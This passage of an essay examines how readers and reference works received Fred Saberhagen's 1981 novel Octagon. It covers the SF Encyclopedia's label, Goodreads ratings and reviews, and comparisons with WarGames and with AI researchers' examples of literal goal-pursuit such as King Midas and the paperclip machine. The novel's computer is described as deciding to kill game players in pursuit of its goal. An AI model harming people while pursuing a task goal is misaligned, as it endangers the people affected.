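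Neither reviewer thought that guessing the culprit did the book much harm. A whodunnit normally depends on concealing the killer, but a thriller can work without that, because the reader still wants to know who will die next and whether anyone will stop the killings. The Goodreads reviewer Wayne, who called the book more of a whodunnit than a science fiction novel, found the ending "a bit of a twist". This need not contradict the earlier reviewers, since someone can suspect the computer from the first chapters and still be surprised by who set it going, or by what happens when the characters find out.

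### A virtual-reality novel without the virtual reality

SF Encyclopedia's entry on Saberhagen lists *Octagon* among a few novels outside his main series that are "of interest". It describes the book as one of the first in which virtual-reality themes begin to dominate his work, and adds that his fiction became increasingly game-like.

The term "virtual reality" fits Starweb best in a broad sense, because the game's web of worlds existed only as data in a computer and players spent weeks thinking about it as if it were a place. The term is odd if it means a simulated place that people can see and move around in, since players of the real game had only paper. If Octagon is read as confusing the game with the world, the novel would also share a common concern of later virtual-reality stories, whether someone inside a simulation can tell that it is one.

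Saberhagen's other books of the time partly support the encyclopedia's label. In 1982 he and Roger Zelazny published *Coils*, whose hero can enter computers with his mind, and he and his wife published their anthology of chess stories. But in 1984 he also co-edited an anthology called *Machines That Kill*, and *Octagon* fits that theme as well as it fits the theme of games. Its computer has at least as much in common with a Berserker as with a simulated world. The label usefully describes where Saberhagen's interests were going, but it omits the killer machine, the feature that later readers noticed most.

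### Readers on Goodreads

By March 2026, 175 people had rated Saberhagen's novel on Goodreads. Twenty-one gave it five stars, 57 gave four, 75 gave three, 16 gave two and 6 gave one, for an average of about 3.4. Most evidently found it decent, and few loved or hated it.

That is a small number of ratings for a book with several editions. Goodreads opened in 2007, 26 years after the first edition, so the raters are not a random sample of everyone who had read the book. If they were, the average for all readers would probably lie between 3.3 and 3.5. The raters either remembered an old paperback well enough to look it up or came across the book much later, often perhaps because they already liked Saberhagen. Either group could be kinder to the book than its original buyers were.

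Only nine people had written reviews, and their most common reservation was the age of the technology, which four mentioned in some form. Wayne, the harshest of the four, called the book "very outdated" and explained that players once sent in their moves by "old time snail-mail". Foxtower thought the book might seem dated to anyone who had never checked calculus homework on a TRS-80, a home computer of the late 1970s. Bill Jones found it a bit dated but good, while Clay remembered "a cool story about a rogue AI" but was not sure how well it had aged.

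Some readers also complained about the pacing. Wayne found the book long-winded in places, and Matt thought it started slowly and ended abruptly. The 2022 reviewer who objected to the rushed climax otherwise considered the novel excellent, and was disappointed mainly because Saberhagen had explained things so carefully until then. A 2015 reviewer writing in Bulgarian was unimpressed but gave no reason, and did not expect the book to become a favourite.

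Three of the nine reviewers praise the book as a prediction, but not all of the same thing. Foxtower, writing in 2012, meant the networked artificial intelligence. Kaz, in 2024, called the book a "mostly correct look into the future of AI" but gave examples that were mostly about devices. The latest reviewer, writing on 4 January 2026, had read the novel when it first came out and was still amazed at "how prescient the author was". This reviewer could not think of a better cautionary book for a world of digital control and emerging AI.

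Foxtower's review matters most because it appeared a decade before chatbots made AI an everyday subject. News about AI may have influenced the other two. The 2026 reader also seems to have relied on a memory several decades old, and people tend to remember the parts of a story that later events have made interesting. Still, this reader was not reacting to the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which the organisations involved began disclosing only that summer.

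Foxtower shows how a reader can find the novel both dated and prophetic. The home computers and turns sent by post belong to 1981, but the computer's reasoning does not depend on them. None of the nine reviewers shares SF Encyclopedia's doubt that the computer's decision to kill is credible. That may reflect how ideas about computers have changed, or it may only mean that 1980s paperbacks with robots on the cover do not attract readers who want a realistic account of machine reasoning.

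### Little sign of influence

*Octagon* appears to have won no awards, and it was not a finalist for the Hugo or the Nebula, the main American science fiction prizes, for novels of 1981. It also seems to have had no film, television or game adaptation. The 1980 Chuck Norris martial arts film *The Octagon* is unrelated. *Dream Park*, which was covered in the same *Ares* column, had sequels and adaptations.

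The film *WarGames* closely resembles *Octagon*, with its teenager, supercomputer and deadly game, but nothing shows that the novel influenced it. Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes began work on the script in 1979, two years before the novel came out, though they could have read it while revising. Break-ins by young computer enthusiasts were already a subject of public interest, and both works could easily have drawn on the same worries.

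Scholars have paid the novel little attention, and none seems to have written a study of it. SF Encyclopedia lists only one book about Saberhagen, a 1991 bibliography by Phil Stephensen-Payne. Its title, *Fred Saberhagen, Berserker Man*, suggests that he was known mainly for his Berserker stories.

No AI researcher appears to have cited *Octagon* either, although its plot would make a convenient example of a computer pursuing its goal literally. Researchers have generally used older or simpler stories. Norbert Wiener, in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), used the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which wishes come true in terrible ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the world into paper clips. Each takes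 a sentence or two to explain and requires no knowledge of postal games.
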